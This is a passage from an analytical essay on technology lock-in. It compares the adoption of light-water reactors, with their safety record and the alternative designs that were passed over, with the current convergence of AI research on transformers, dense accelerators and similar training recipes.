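On cost and reliability, the evidence best fits Liebowitz and Margolis's first degree of path dependence, in which early events affect the outcome but do no harm. Gas-graphite looked cheaper in the 1950s but ran less reliably than pressurised water, and Britain's AGRs were very late. Heavy water was a serious competitor and in 1990 looked better than light water. At that point, it was reasonable to see the choice of light water as second-degree path dependence, a loss that nobody could have foreseen. But heavy water's advantage in lifetime load factor had disappeared by 2003, and the main cost study in its favour came from a utility committed to it. Heavy water could still be moderately cheaper, particularly for an owner that can borrow cheaply. Nobody has built enough of both types under the same conditions to rule this out.

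The case that choosing light water was a third-degree, or avoidable, mistake is weak. It would need evidence that buyers knew, or could cheaply have found out, that another type would serve them better, and the estimates they had differed by a factor of three or more. The stronger criticism is that utilities ordered plants too quickly. They could have waited a few years to see what the first large plants cost, and people such as Philip Sporn had warned them about the prices. Waiting would have meant burning more coal, but it might have saved them from ordering dozens of plants that cost several times what they expected. They could have made that mistake with any type of reactor.

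## Were safer reactors passed over?

Utilities have little reason to regret choosing light water on grounds of cost or reliability, but some critics think the industry gave up a safer reactor. *Technology lock-in accidents*, a short essay that cites Cowan's work, argues that the commitment to light water kept out a safer and cheaper design, the molten-salt reactor. Testing the safety claim requires knowing what each type of reactor does when its cooling fails.

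### Heat after shutdown

Decay heat comes from hundreds of kinds of radioactive nuclei, each decaying at its own rate. An exact calculation has to follow them all, as *Calculation of Decay Heat* explains, but engineers often use a simple approximation known as the Way–Wigner formula:

*P* / *P*₀ ≈ 0.0622 × [*t*^−0.2 − (*t* + *T*)^−0.2]

Here *P* is the decay heat, *P*₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, *t* is the number of seconds since shutdown and *T* is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. If a reactor ran at full power for a year (about 31.5 million seconds) and has been off for an hour (3,600 seconds), the first term in the brackets is 0.194 and the second is 0.032. The decay heat is therefore 0.0622 × 0.162, or about 1% of full power.

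The table shows the formula's results for a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, typical of a large power station, and for one producing 50 megawatts, closer to the output of an early submarine reactor.

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | 3,000 MW reactor | 50 MW reactor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 3.7% | 112 MW | 1.9 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW | 0.5 MW |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW | 0.2 MW |
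| 1 week | 0.24% | 7 MW | 0.1 MW |
| 1 month | 0.13% | 4 MW | 0.07 MW |

These figures are rough. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat*, the formula should come within a factor of two of measured values and usually overestimate them. But a US Energy Department handbook, *Decay Heat*, gives about 2% after an hour, twice the formula's result.

Even 30 megawatts takes a lot of cooling, as Touran (2011) points out. That much heat would boil away about 48 tonnes of water an hour, compared with less than one tonne for half a megawatt. A large core also loses heat less easily through its surface. If two cores have the same shape and power per cubic metre, the one with 60 times the power has 60 times the volume but only about 15 times the surface area, so each square metre has to shed about four times as much heat.

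### How size led to emergency cooling

In the early 1960s, American safety reviewers relied heavily on containment, the strong sealed building around a reactor. They assumed that if a cooling pipe broke and the fuel melted, the building would hold the radioactive material. That was believable for a 200-megawatt plant. By 1966 utilities were ordering plants four or five times as powerful, well before anyone had experience with plants that large, and wanted to build some of them near cities. The molten fuel from such a plant might melt through the reactor vessel and then through the concrete floor. Engineers called this the China syndrome because the fuel would be moving down into the earth, as if toward China.

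The Atomic Energy Commission's independent safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, were already uneasy about reactor size. In 1965 their chairman, W. D. Manly, wrote that a pressure vessel was very unlikely to rupture, but that it would become prudent to design for a rupture as reactors grew larger, more numerous and closer to cities. The committee's *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program* (1965) identified another open question, how the temperature of a core changes after it loses its coolant. Two years later a task force concluded that molten fuel could breach the containment. Regulators could no longer rely on the containment building to hold a meltdown, so they had to make sure that emergency cooling prevented one.

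When a large pipe breaks in a pressurised-water plant, much of the water flashes into steam and escapes. The chain reaction stops because the water was also the moderator, but decay heat continues. As the pressure falls, emergency tanks of water held under gas pressure empty into the vessel. Electric pumps then take over, powered by diesel generators if the grid has failed. The system has only minutes to cover the fuel before it overheats. The zirconium alloy that encloses the fuel solved the Navy's corrosion problem, but in a large core without cooling it can reach around 1,200°C, at which point it reacts quickly with steam and produces hydrogen and more heat.

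Nobody had shown that an emergency cooling system would work in a large reactor. According to the Idaho National Laboratory, no safety test there or anywhere else had reproduced a loss of coolant on that scale. Around the start of 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model, and escaping steam carried most of the water out through the break. The model was too small and simple to show what would happen in a real plant, but the result added to a long public dispute.

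The Union of Concerned Scientists became one of the main critics. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019), the group was finishing a study of Boston's air pollution when Dan Ford brought it an opinion from the Commission's own safety advisers about radioactive releases. A study by a group of physicists, summarized in *Physics Today* in 1975, still recommended much more safety research. In December 1978, engineers drained the coolant from a working test reactor for the first time, at the 50-megawatt LOFT in Idaho, and the fuel stayed cooler than they had predicted. Emergency cooling was therefore better than its critics had feared, but utilities had ordered more than a hundred reactors before that test.

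### Safety from physics and safety from equipment

Emergency cooling is an example of engineered safety, which depends on added equipment such as pumps, valves and backup power. Inherent safety follows from a design's physics and materials, without equipment or operators having to act. Most reactors have some of each. A light-water reactor has one valuable inherent protection, since losing the water stops the chain reaction. Its main weaknesses are that it packs a lot of power into a small core and keeps its water under high pressure. These are typical figures:

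| Reactor | Heat per cubic metre of core (megawatts) | Coolant pressure (atmospheres) | What holds the pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressurised water | About 100 | About 155 | Thick steel vessel |
| Boiling water | About 50 | About 70 | Steel vessel |
| CANDU heavy water | About 12 | About 100 | Hundreds of narrow tubes |
| British AGR | About 3 | About 40 | Concrete vessel |
| Helium-cooled pebble bed (HTR-PM) | 3.2 | About 70 | Steel vessel |
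| Sodium-cooled fast | 300 or more | Close to 1 | Thin-walled tank |
| Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment | About 3 | Close to 1 | Thin-walled vessel |

An hour after shutdown, a cubic metre of pressurised-water core gives off about 1 megawatt of heat, and a cubic metre of pebble bed about 0.03. Without cooling, the pressurised-water core would heat up by about 50°C a minute and the pebble bed by about 1°C. Pressure also matters, because water at 300°C boils violently when a pipe breaks. Sodium and molten salt stay liquid at ordinary pressure, so a leak doesn't empty the vessel in seconds. But a sodium-cooled core produces even more heat per cubic metre than a light-water core, and it depends on the sodium to carry that heat away.

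### Draining the fuel away

Oak Ridge ran the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment from 1965 to 1969. Its fuel was uranium dissolved in a fluoride salt at about 650°C, which flowed through channels in a graphite core. *Experience with the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment* (Haubenreich and Engel, 1970) describes its drain system. A plug of frozen salt blocked the drain pipe, and a stream of cooling air kept the plug solid. If operators turned off the air, or a power failure stopped it for long enough, the plug melted in 10 to 15 minutes and the fuel ran down into tanks. The tanks contained no graphite, so the chain reaction couldn't continue there. The reactor's full power was 8 megawatts, so an hour after shutdown its decay heat was about 80 kilowatts. Water-filled tubes in the tanks could remove up to 100 kilowatts.

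The reactor ran well for a first attempt. It sustained a chain reaction 80% of the time during its last 15 months on the original fuel. Engineers then removed the uranium from the salt and replaced it with uranium-233, which no reactor had used before. Much of the early trouble came from ordinary machinery. Oil vapour clogged the gas lines, and a cooling blower broke apart in July 1966 and took 11 weeks to replace.

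*Module 9*, an Oak Ridge briefing for American regulators (Holcomb, 2017), reports that the molten-salt reactor ran for 13,172 hours at full power, or about a year and a half. During one experiment a control rod stuck in the withdrawn position, and the power rose, then fell without anyone intervening. But the briefing also lists problems with materials. Neutrons made the reactor vessel brittle, and tellurium from fission caused surface cracks that would be unacceptable in thin parts meant to last for decades. One of the freeze valves cracked the last time it was used, because of an earlier modification. The stored salt later released uranium into the ventilation system, and the clean-up cost tens of millions of dollars.

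The experiment is good evidence that engineers can operate a molten-salt reactor. It is much weaker evidence that a large one would be safer than a light-water plant, because the experimental reactor generated no electricity, a large power station produces nearly 400 times as much heat, and nobody deliberately subjected the reactor to a severe accident.

### A core that shut itself down

On 3 April 1986, engineers at EBR-II, a sodium-cooled fast reactor in Idaho, ran two tests designed to imitate severe accidents (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987, *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*). The reactor produced 62.5 megawatts of heat and about 20 megawatts of electricity. Both tests started from full power with the normal automatic shutdown disabled or left unused. In the first, the engineers switched off the pumps that pushed sodium through the core.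 In the second, they stopped the flow that carried heat from the reactor to the steam plant.

Both times the reactor shut itself down. The sodium got hotter and the metal parts of the core expanded, which let more neutrons escape and pushed *k* below 1. In the second test, the sodium entering the core had warmed by only about 42°C by the time the chain reaction died away. Neither test damaged the reactor.

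The engineers had approached these tests gradually. They carried out 19 tests of lost coolant flow, starting in May 1985 at one-sixth of full power. They kept a special emergency shutdown ready in case the temperature rose too far, and disconnected the control-rod motors because accidentally withdrawing the rods could have overheated the fuel. The pumps also took at least a minute and a half to slow down. If the pumps had stopped abruptly at high power, the engineers would have needed the emergency shutdown.

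The result also depends on the fuel. EBR-II used metal fuel, which stays fairly cool because it conducts heat well. Uranium oxide fuel runs much hotter and cools a lot when the power falls, which makes the chain reaction harder to stop. Planchon and colleagues therefore expect a core with oxide fuel to do much worse in the same accidents. Most large sodium-cooled reactors have used oxide. The tests also didn't cover sodium fires or sudden power surges, so they support a claim about only one kind of accident in one kind of fast reactor.

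### Cooling without power

China's HTR-PM provides the largest test of an alternative reactor's cooling. The plant has two pebble-bed reactors, and each ball of fuel contains thousands of coated uranium particles. The tests took place on 23 August and 1 September 2023 (Dong 2025, *Testing the feasibility of multi-module HTR NPP*). Engineers from Tsinghua University ran each reactor at 200 megawatts of heat and then cut the power to its helium blower and water pump. They tracked the temperatures for 50 hours (Duckett, *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test*). The temperature peaked at around 900°C, well below the fuel's safety limit of 1,620°C. Earlier tests of this kind had used reactors no larger than 45 megawatts.

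The German safety organisation GRS is more cautious about the result. Its *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant* explains that in the tests, the shutdown rods dropped in as usual and the helium stayed under pressure. The tests therefore showed that decay heat could escape unaided, but engineers have only calculated what would happen if the helium leaked out. GRS says the HTR-PM has inherently safe characteristics but objects to calling the whole reactor inherently safe, because air or water could still enter the core and attack the graphite.

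A Japanese test at a smaller helium-cooled reactor, the HTTR, covers one of these gaps. Engineers stopped the coolant flow at full power and kept the control rods out. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, reports that the fuel stayed below its 1,600°C limit and that its temperature settled at about 800°C as the reactor's power fell.

Dong notes that designers usually limit pebble-bed reactors to about 200 megawatts of heat so that they can cool themselves, which means it would take 15 of them to match one large light-water reactor. The Chinese engineers, quoted in Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*, estimate that electricity from the HTR-PM also costs about 20% more than electricity from commercial pressurised-water plants, but they expect mass production to close the gap.

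Water-cooled reactors can also be safer when they are small. According to Dong, Alvin Weinberg, who had directed Oak Ridge during the molten-salt experiment, thought the designs most likely to achieve inherent safety on a commercial scale were the modular gas-cooled reactor and a pressurised-water reactor with its main cooling equipment inside the vessel. So part of the danger that critics blame on light water comes from building reactors large and compact, which utilities did because they expected it to save money.

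### Lyman's case against the alternatives

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, considers existing reactors far too vulnerable to accidents like Fukushima, but he finds little evidence that the alternatives would be much safer (*"Advanced" Isn't Always Better*, 2021). He rates sodium-cooled and molten-salt reactors as less safe than light-water reactors, and says there is too little information to rate helium-cooled ones.

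Lyman's main objection to sodium-cooled reactors, besides the fact that sodium burns, is that a large one can gain power if its coolant boils. The EBR-II tests don't contradict this, because their sodium stayed well below its boiling point. When coolant boils in a small core, many neutrons escape and the power tends to fall. A large core loses fewer neutrons, and Lyman argues that designers can't completely remove the problem at commercial size. A small sodium reactor may therefore lose some of its inherent safety as engineers enlarge it, much as a submarine reactor became harder to cool when they turned it into a power station.

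Lyman warns that the hot fuel in a molten-salt reactor could destroy the reactor within minutes of a loss of cooling. The plug at Oak Ridge took 10 to 15 minutes to melt. That was fast enough for a core producing about 3 megawatts per cubic metre but might be too slow for a more compact commercial design. Molten-salt fuel also releases large amounts of radioactive gas in normal operation, which operators have to trap and store, whereas solid fuel holds most of that gas in place.

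Lyman rates helium-cooled reactors most favourably, though he doubts that manufacturers can make the coated fuel to a consistently high standard. One recent fuel test in Idaho ended early because too much radioactive material was escaping. He also criticises designers for leaving out the leak-tight containment that light-water plants have. According to GRS, the designers reason that the coatings hold back most of the radioactive material and filters can catch the rest. This is sensible if the fuel is as good as its makers believe, but it makes safety depend heavily on the coatings. The Chinese tests came after Lyman's 2021 report and strengthen the case for helium, although they didn't test a leak.

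Lyman's ratings are judgements because, he explains, the detailed safety calculations available for light-water reactors don't yet exist for their rivals, and there is far less operating data to check such calculations against. A believer in lock-in can fairly reply that light water has the data because it won the market, but a regulator still has to decide whether an unfamiliar reactor is safe, and can't credit it with experience it might have had.

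### Accidents in the other families

The operating history of the alternatives includes several serious accidents.

| Accident | Reactor | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Windscale, Britain, 1957 | Air-cooled graphite, built to make plutonium | Operators heated the core to release energy stored in the graphite. Fuel caught fire and burned for days, and the government banned milk from about 500 square kilometres. |
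| Fermi 1, United States, 1966 | Sodium-cooled fast breeder | A loose zirconium plate blocked the coolant and part of the fuel melted. |
| Lucens, Switzerland, 1969 | Heavy water, cooled by carbon dioxide | Corrosion blocked the flow and a pressure tube burst. The core partly melted and contaminated the cavern around it. |
| Saint-Laurent, France, 1969 and 1980 | Gas-graphite | A refuelling error and then a loose metal sheet cut off cooling to some of the fuel, which melted. |
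| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | Graphite, cooled by ordinary water | A surge of power blew the reactor apart, and the graphite burned. |

In four of these accidents, fuel lost its cooling while the chain reaction was running. Fermi 1 used low-pressure coolant, and Saint-Laurent's cores produced little heat per cubic metre, but neither advantage kept the fuel from melting when something blocked its coolant. The damage at both was small, and neither released much radioactive material.

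In a light-water reactor, boiling reduces the power, an inherent property that Chernobyl's reactor lacked. There, ordinary water carried heat away and absorbed some neutrons, while graphite did most of the moderating. When the water boiled, it absorbed fewer neutrons and the graphite kept slowing the rest, so the power rose and boiled more water. Lyman calls this a major reason for the explosion. The accident is a strong argument against combining graphite with water, but not against combining it with helium, which absorbs hardly any neutrons.

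### Light water's own record

In well over 10,000 reactor-years of operation, the worst accidents at light-water power stations have melted four reactor cores, one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and three at Fukushima in Japan. Fast reactors have had at least two partial meltdowns in only a few hundred reactor-years, but both happened in early machines, so comparing them with mature light-water reactors exaggerates the difference between the two types. Early light-water reactors had deadly accidents too, including one in 1961 at a small Army boiling-water reactor in Idaho, which killed its three operators after one of them pulled a control rod too far out.

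At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve opened to relieve pressure and then failed to close. According to *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* in The New Atlantis, the operators mistook the loss of water for a leak they already knew about. The emergency cooling had started automatically, but they turned it down because misleading instrument readings made them think the system was too full. About half the core melted. The containment, a separate engineered defence, still kept in almost all the radioactive material.

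The reactors at Fukushima shut down automatically when an earthquake struck in March 2011. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the backup generators. The three reactors were still producing decay heat, which the Way–Wigner formula estimates at about 15 megawatts for the smallest and 25 megawatts for each of the other two. Their operators couldn't keep the fuel covered with water. The zirconium reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which exploded. Limiting the harm cost Japanese taxpayers $188 billion, according to The New Atlantis. Radiation had killed one worker as of 2018, but the evacuation of more than 150,000 people led to many more deaths.

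Fukushima is the best argument for inherent cooling, because engineers at HTR-PM cut off the power in much the same way and the fuel stayed intact. Fukushima's operators might also have avoided the accident with a higher sea wall or with generators on higher ground. Either change would have been cheaper than a new type of reactor, but somebody had to foresee the flood, whereas a reactor that cools itself protects against power failures nobody has foreseen.

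Newer light-water reactors can also do some of their cooling without pumps. The Westinghouse AP1000, a large pressurised-water reactor, has water tanks that drain into the reactor by gravity and a steel containment that passes heat to the outside air. It is designed to cool itself for three days without pumps or diesel generators. Engineers call this passive safety. This is still engineered safety, because valves have to open and someone must eventually refill a tank, but it would have helped at Fukushima. Lyman argues that light-water reactors can adopt nearly all the innovations that developers claim for rival designs. He also notes that the AP1000 took more than 30 years to get from research to generating its first electricity in 2018, so most of the world's light-water reactors still depend on pumps.

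### How Milton Shaw narrowed the choice

In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission was paying for both safety experiments and work on alternative reactors, but Milton Shaw changed that after he took charge of its reactor development in 1964. Shaw had worked for Rickover and led the team that built Shippingport. Rofer (2015) reconstructs what followed in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* She was a young employee in the reactor division at Los Alamos when the government abruptly closed it.

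Rofer finds that from about 1968 Shaw turned his division's resources towards a single goal, the sodium-cooled fast breeder. The national laboratories lost their research on rival designs, and Shaw cut back and later ended their safety research. He seems to have hardly consulted their senior staff. Weinberg was reportedly livid, and Albert Crewe, the director of Argonne, had already protested in 1967 that his laboratory's purpose was "not to build submarines but to produce knowledge".

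Electricity demand was rising fast and uranium seemed scarce, so Shaw had reason to think a reactor that made more fuel than it used was essential. Shippingport and the naval reactors had also run for a decade without a serious accident, which could suggest that engineers had solved the safety problems. But those reactors were small, and their record was weak evidence about the safety of plants with many times as much decay heat. Shaw also went further in narrowing the options than his old boss, Hyman Rickover, who had tried both sodium and water before settling on water.

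The breeder programme failed. It was slow and expensive, prospectors found more uranium, and governments began to worry that breeders would spread plutonium suitable for weapons. The United States never finished the planned prototype at Clinch River in Tennessee. The favoured design also had a severe hazard of its own, an accident that could wreck the core. In its *Report on Hypothetical Core Disruptive Accident for Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactors* (1976), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was still considering whether designers should have to allow for such an accident.

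### Did this matter more than the Navy's choice?

Rofer thinks Shaw's decision probably did more to shape the American nuclear industry, and the opposition to it, than any other since the Manhattan Project. That would include the Navy's choice of water. But Shaw's decision can't explain why light water won, because American utilities had ordered 63 reactors between 1963 and 1967, nearly all light-water, before he narrowed the programme. It better explains why so few alternatives were ready when light-water orders collapsed in the mid-1970s. The Navy had given one design a head start, and Shaw then stopped much of the work that might have shown whether another design was better.

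The Navy also influenced his decision. Rofer argues that he brought Rickover's narrow focus and chain of command to laboratories that were used to exploring several designs at once. Someone who blames the Navy for lock-in could count this as a second way the naval programme contributed to it.

Her argument about safety is harder to assess. She points out that Three Mile Island and Fukushima both involved a loss of coolant, the kind of accident Shaw had stopped studying, and suggests that more research could have led to changes in time to prevent them. But the main planned experiment concerned a large broken pipe, whereas Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve and Fukushima with a flood. Research on broken pipes might have broadened to cover such accidents, but even then plant owners might not have acted on the findings.

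The break was also less complete than Rofer suggests. *ACRS Comments on a Core Retention System* (1971), from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, records a meeting with Shaw that January about ways to catch a molten core. The LOFT project survived. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety regulation in 1975 and has had its own research office from the start, although Rofer writes that it has no money for safety research. Oak Ridge ran its molten-salt reactor until the end of 1969 and continued a smaller programme into the 1970s. Rofer worked from public sources and acknowledges that explaining Shaw's motives would take research in the Commission's archives.

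She is most convincing about the knowledge the United States gave up. Holcomb reports that metallurgists at Oak Ridge found they could reduce the tellurium cracking by adding 1 to 2% niobium to the reactor's alloy. A larger prototype could have shown whether this was enough, and whether the drain system would still work with much more heat to remove. The decision to stop testing rival reactors comes closest of any in this history to Liebowitz and Margolis's third degree of path dependence, an avoidable mistake. The laboratory directors objected at the time, and continuing to test a few rivals would have cost far less than building power stations. Nobody can say whether those tests would have produced a safer reactor.

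## What keeps today's AI architecture in place

Milton Shaw narrowed American reactor research by taking money away from rival designs. Nobody has that kind of authority over AI, yet almost all the leading developers use the same kind of chip and network, and train their networks in much the same way. This may be because they are locked in or because they have found what works best.

### Four choices that usually go together

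People who worry about AI lock-in can mean any of four things. The first is the chips, which are accelerators built for dense arithmetic, meaning they multiply whole tables of numbers without skipping any entries. The second is the learning method, gradient descent, which trains a neural network by slightly adjusting its parameters many times. The third is the architecture, the transformer. The fourth is the training recipe, which starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge quantity of text. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.

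| Choice | Today's standard | Possible replacements | Do they run well on today's accelerators? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Dense-arithmetic accelerators | Optical chips, or neuromorphic chips that pass brief pulses as nerve cells do | They would replace them |
| Way of learning | Gradient descent in neural networks | Logical rules, evolutionary search | Often badly |
| AI architecture | Transformer | Recurrent, convolutional and state-space networks | Some well, some badly |
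| Training recipe | Text pretraining, then reinforcement learning | Text diffusion, learning from video or simulations | Mostly well |

Changing the chips would be the most disruptive, because everything else has to run on them.

A switch to text diffusion would change the recipe but leave the transformer and the chips in place. Text diffusion starts with a blank or scrambled passage and refines all of it over several rounds. Most text-diffusion models contain a transformer, and they work on many tokens at once, which suits accelerators well. The choices of recipe, architecture and chips are easy to confuse. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), for example, warns that hardware tuned for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion.

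### From video games to language models

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how ideas win because they suit the available tools, and neural networks once lost out for this reason. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, which works out how much each parameter contributed to a network's error. But a general-purpose processor, or CPU, mostly executes instructions in sequence and exchanges data with its memory through one narrow channel, so it couldn't handle networks with many layers. Most AI researchers instead wrote explicit logical rules, an approach called symbolic AI, for which the programming languages LISP and Prolog were ideal. Hooker thinks these languages helped keep symbolic AI popular from the 1960s to the mid-1980s.

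Graphics chips, or GPUs, contain many small units that work side by side because video games have to apply the same simple arithmetic to huge numbers of points and pixels. Neural networks need much the same kind of arithmetic, and in the 2000s researchers began training them on GPUs. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

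Neural networks and the chips that run them came to shape each other. Neural networks became profitable, so companies designed chips such as Google's TPUs around matrix multiplication, the operation the networks use most. Programmers wrote software for those chips, which made neural networks easier to build and brought in more users.

The transformer suited this hardware better than the recurrent networks that had dominated language work. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and needs the result of each step before it can begin the next, so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps however many arithmetic units the chip has. In training, a transformer processes the whole passage together. Comparing every token with every other requires up to a million scores, but the chip can calculate them in parallel. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026)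 credits this parallelism with making much larger training runs possible.

Engineers have since altered the transformer to suit the chips. When a transformer writes, it produces one token at a time, and for each new token the chip has to reread the model's parameters and a stored record of the earlier tokens, called the key-value cache. Fetching these numbers takes longer than the arithmetic, so the arithmetic units are often idle. The cache's size in bytes, at two bytes per number, is

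2 × layers × stored sets per layer × numbers per set × tokens × 2

The first 2 is there because each set has two parts, keys and values. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 has 32 layers, 32 sets per layer and 128 numbers per set. At 131,072 tokens, its cache would take 68.7 gigabytes, five times as much as the model. A similar-sized version of Llama 3 keeps only 8 sets per layer and shares them, which reduces the cache to 17.2 gigabytes.

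A rival architecture has to compete with a transformer that engineers have spent nine years fitting to the chips it runs on. But the transformer's cache grows with the length of the text, which is a reason to consider alternatives. State-space networks keep a running summary of fixed size, so they have much less to fetch when a text is long.

### Did gamers play the Navy's part?

Gamers funded years of chip development before AI researchers had a use for the chips, much as the US Navy funded light-water reactors for its own purposes. According to Hooker, several specialised machines for neural networks failed in the 1980s and 1990s because they had no consumer market to support them.

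But the Navy chose a reactor type and paid the companies that later sold it to utilities, whereas gamers had no say in what AI researchers did with GPUs. Games and neural networks also both depend on parallel arithmetic, while the compact core that a submarine needs is not very important in a power station. Researchers had argued in the 1980s, long before anyone tried GPUs, that neural networks would need massive parallelism. So gaming better explains when neural networks took off than why researchers might have chosen the wrong architecture.

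Standard hardware could still have influenced the choice between kinds of neural network. In *spiking* networks, which are closer to biology, neurons save energy by responding only when their inputs change. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) says these networks never caught on largely because they are hard to run on standard hardware.

Military funding influenced the choice of design less in AI than in nuclear power. The US Navy helped pay for the perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s, but symbolic AI then dominated the field for decades. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the Connection Machine, a parallel computer from 1985 that Hooker says was better suited to symbolic AI than to neural networks. Its maker went bankrupt after the funding ran out. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes broader public support for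 the technology companies that now lead AI, from the military origins of the internet to government research spending and tax relief. This support resembles the cap on nuclear operators' liability, which helped the whole industry rather than one design.

Technology companies are a closer match for the Navy. Google's researchers developed the transformer for translation, and Google had plenty of text, computers and uses for the result. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) found that companies published relatively more on advertising, recommendations and GPU software, and universities relatively more on medical scans, health care and law. A method that needs enormous amounts of data suits an advertising business better than a hospital. Hospitals now use tools built on the transformer too, much as utilities adopted a reactor first built for submarines.

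### Why a new idea starts behind

Fishman and Hancox-Li describe two waves of convergence in AI research. Around 2015 deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, pushed other methods to the margins. Transformers then replaced many of the specialised networks for language and images. Both waves created increasing returns to adoption, because each left behind software, published results and researchers who knew how to make the winning method work. Someone who tries a different method has to do without these and is less likely to get an exciting result.

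Capsule networks show how this can affect an unusual design. Their inventors wanted a network that would better track how an object's parts fit together. Hooker reports that capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, which couldn't do some of the necessary operations efficiently. This made it expensive to test them at a large scale, where they might have failed even on better-suited hardware.

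According to Hooker, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and pays off only if the chip's use lasts more than three years. Designers therefore optimise for models that already have customers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet common, which creates demand for them. This is more likely to work for a modest change, such as skipping zeros in a table, than for a method that needs a completely different chip.

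Benchmarks, the standard tasks on which researchers compare models, can reinforce the same pattern. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) warn that benchmarks can form a feedback loop with particular types of model. If most benchmarks consist of written questions, researchers will improve the models that are good at answering them and then write harder questions.

Convergence also has benefits. Fishman and Hancox-Li acknowledge that vision and language researchers can now read each other's papers and borrow each other's techniques, which parallels the case for standardising on one reactor.

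Seol (2026) goes further in *The Giant Hippocampus*, arguing that AI has become a "structural monoculture". Regions of the brain's cortex differ in structure according to what they do, while AI developers use the same repeated block for text, images and sound. Seol blames the economics of GPUs and proposes a system of differently built modules. A common counterexample is the mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Seol rejects it because the sub-networks, though specialised, all have the same structure.

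He is right about mixture-of-experts models. The argument from the brain is weaker, because evolution had to economise on energy and experience. Seol notes that convolutional networks, which have assumptions about images built into their structure, learned to recognise images from less data than later designs needed. This helps a lot when data is scarce, but less for a company with billions of images.

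### Is AI research narrowing?

Klinger and colleagues are among the few researchers to mention reactors and AI together. They cite Cowan's reactor study for its example of an inferior design that became hard to abandon, and ask whether deep learning could follow the same path. They measure a loss of variety in research, which is one likely sign of lock-in, but don't develop the comparison with reactors.

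The study began with 1.84 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020 and identified those about AI from their subject labels and vocabulary. A program then sorted the words in the abstracts into more than 550 usable topics. One measure of variety adds up the squares of the topics' shares. If ten topics each have 10% of the papers, the total is 0.1. If one topic has 55% and the other nine have 5% each, it is 0.325, about the same as for three equal topics. Other measures also account for how much the topics differ from each other.

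By most of these measures, variety rose sharply after 2012 and levelled off around 2017, with some signs of decline but no clear narrowing. Papers involving companies were less varied than the rest on every measure. But when the researchers compared 188 organisations and allowed for how much each one published, companies differed from other organisations by a statistically clear margin in only 5 of 18 versions of the analysis. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the least varied institutions, alongside Google and Microsoft. Papers involving a company received about twice as many citations as other papers, even after allowing for topic, so companies may influence research well beyond their share of it.

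That data ends before ChatGPT. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of pairs of papers published between 2015 and 2025. Computer science papers grew more alike at a nearly constant rate, though this has slowed slightly since 2021. The similarity of mathematics and physics papers hardly changed. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the trend in computer science to researchers gathering around deep learning and generative AI. But they studied all of computer science, so the trend could reflect people moving into AI without AI itself becoming narrower.

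Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, looked specifically at AI, using 80,814 papers from five leading conferences:

| Year | All papers | Papers with "language model" among their keywords |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 8,733 | Fewer than 340 |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 |

The share of papers about language models rose from under 4% to 19% in three years. But the number of papers on other topics also nearly doubled, from about 8,400 to 16,100, so those topics did not necessarily lose researchers.

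The speed of the change is evidence against lock-in to particular research topics. Diffusion models, used mainly to generate images, rose almost as suddenly as language models, from about 128 papers in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. But both are neural networks trained by gradient descent on accelerators. Researchers seem to change topics easily as long as they can keep their chips and training method. Keywords don't show whether they are also keeping the transformer, because a paper on diffusion or robotics may use one without listing it.

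### Transformer chips and a $900 billion commitment

Start-ups including Etched and d-Matrix are designing chips specifically for transformers. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) explains that if a model uses an operation that a specialised chip doesn't support, another processor has to do that part, and much of the gain in speed and energy efficiency disappears. A company that had filled its data centres with transformer-only chips would therefore have a strong reason to reject a different architecture. Few companies are in that position so far. Patel and Singh report that GPUs, which engineers can program for many kinds of network, still bring in about 80% of accelerator revenue.

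AI involves much larger sums than any in the reactor story. In an updated stock-market filing in November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue.

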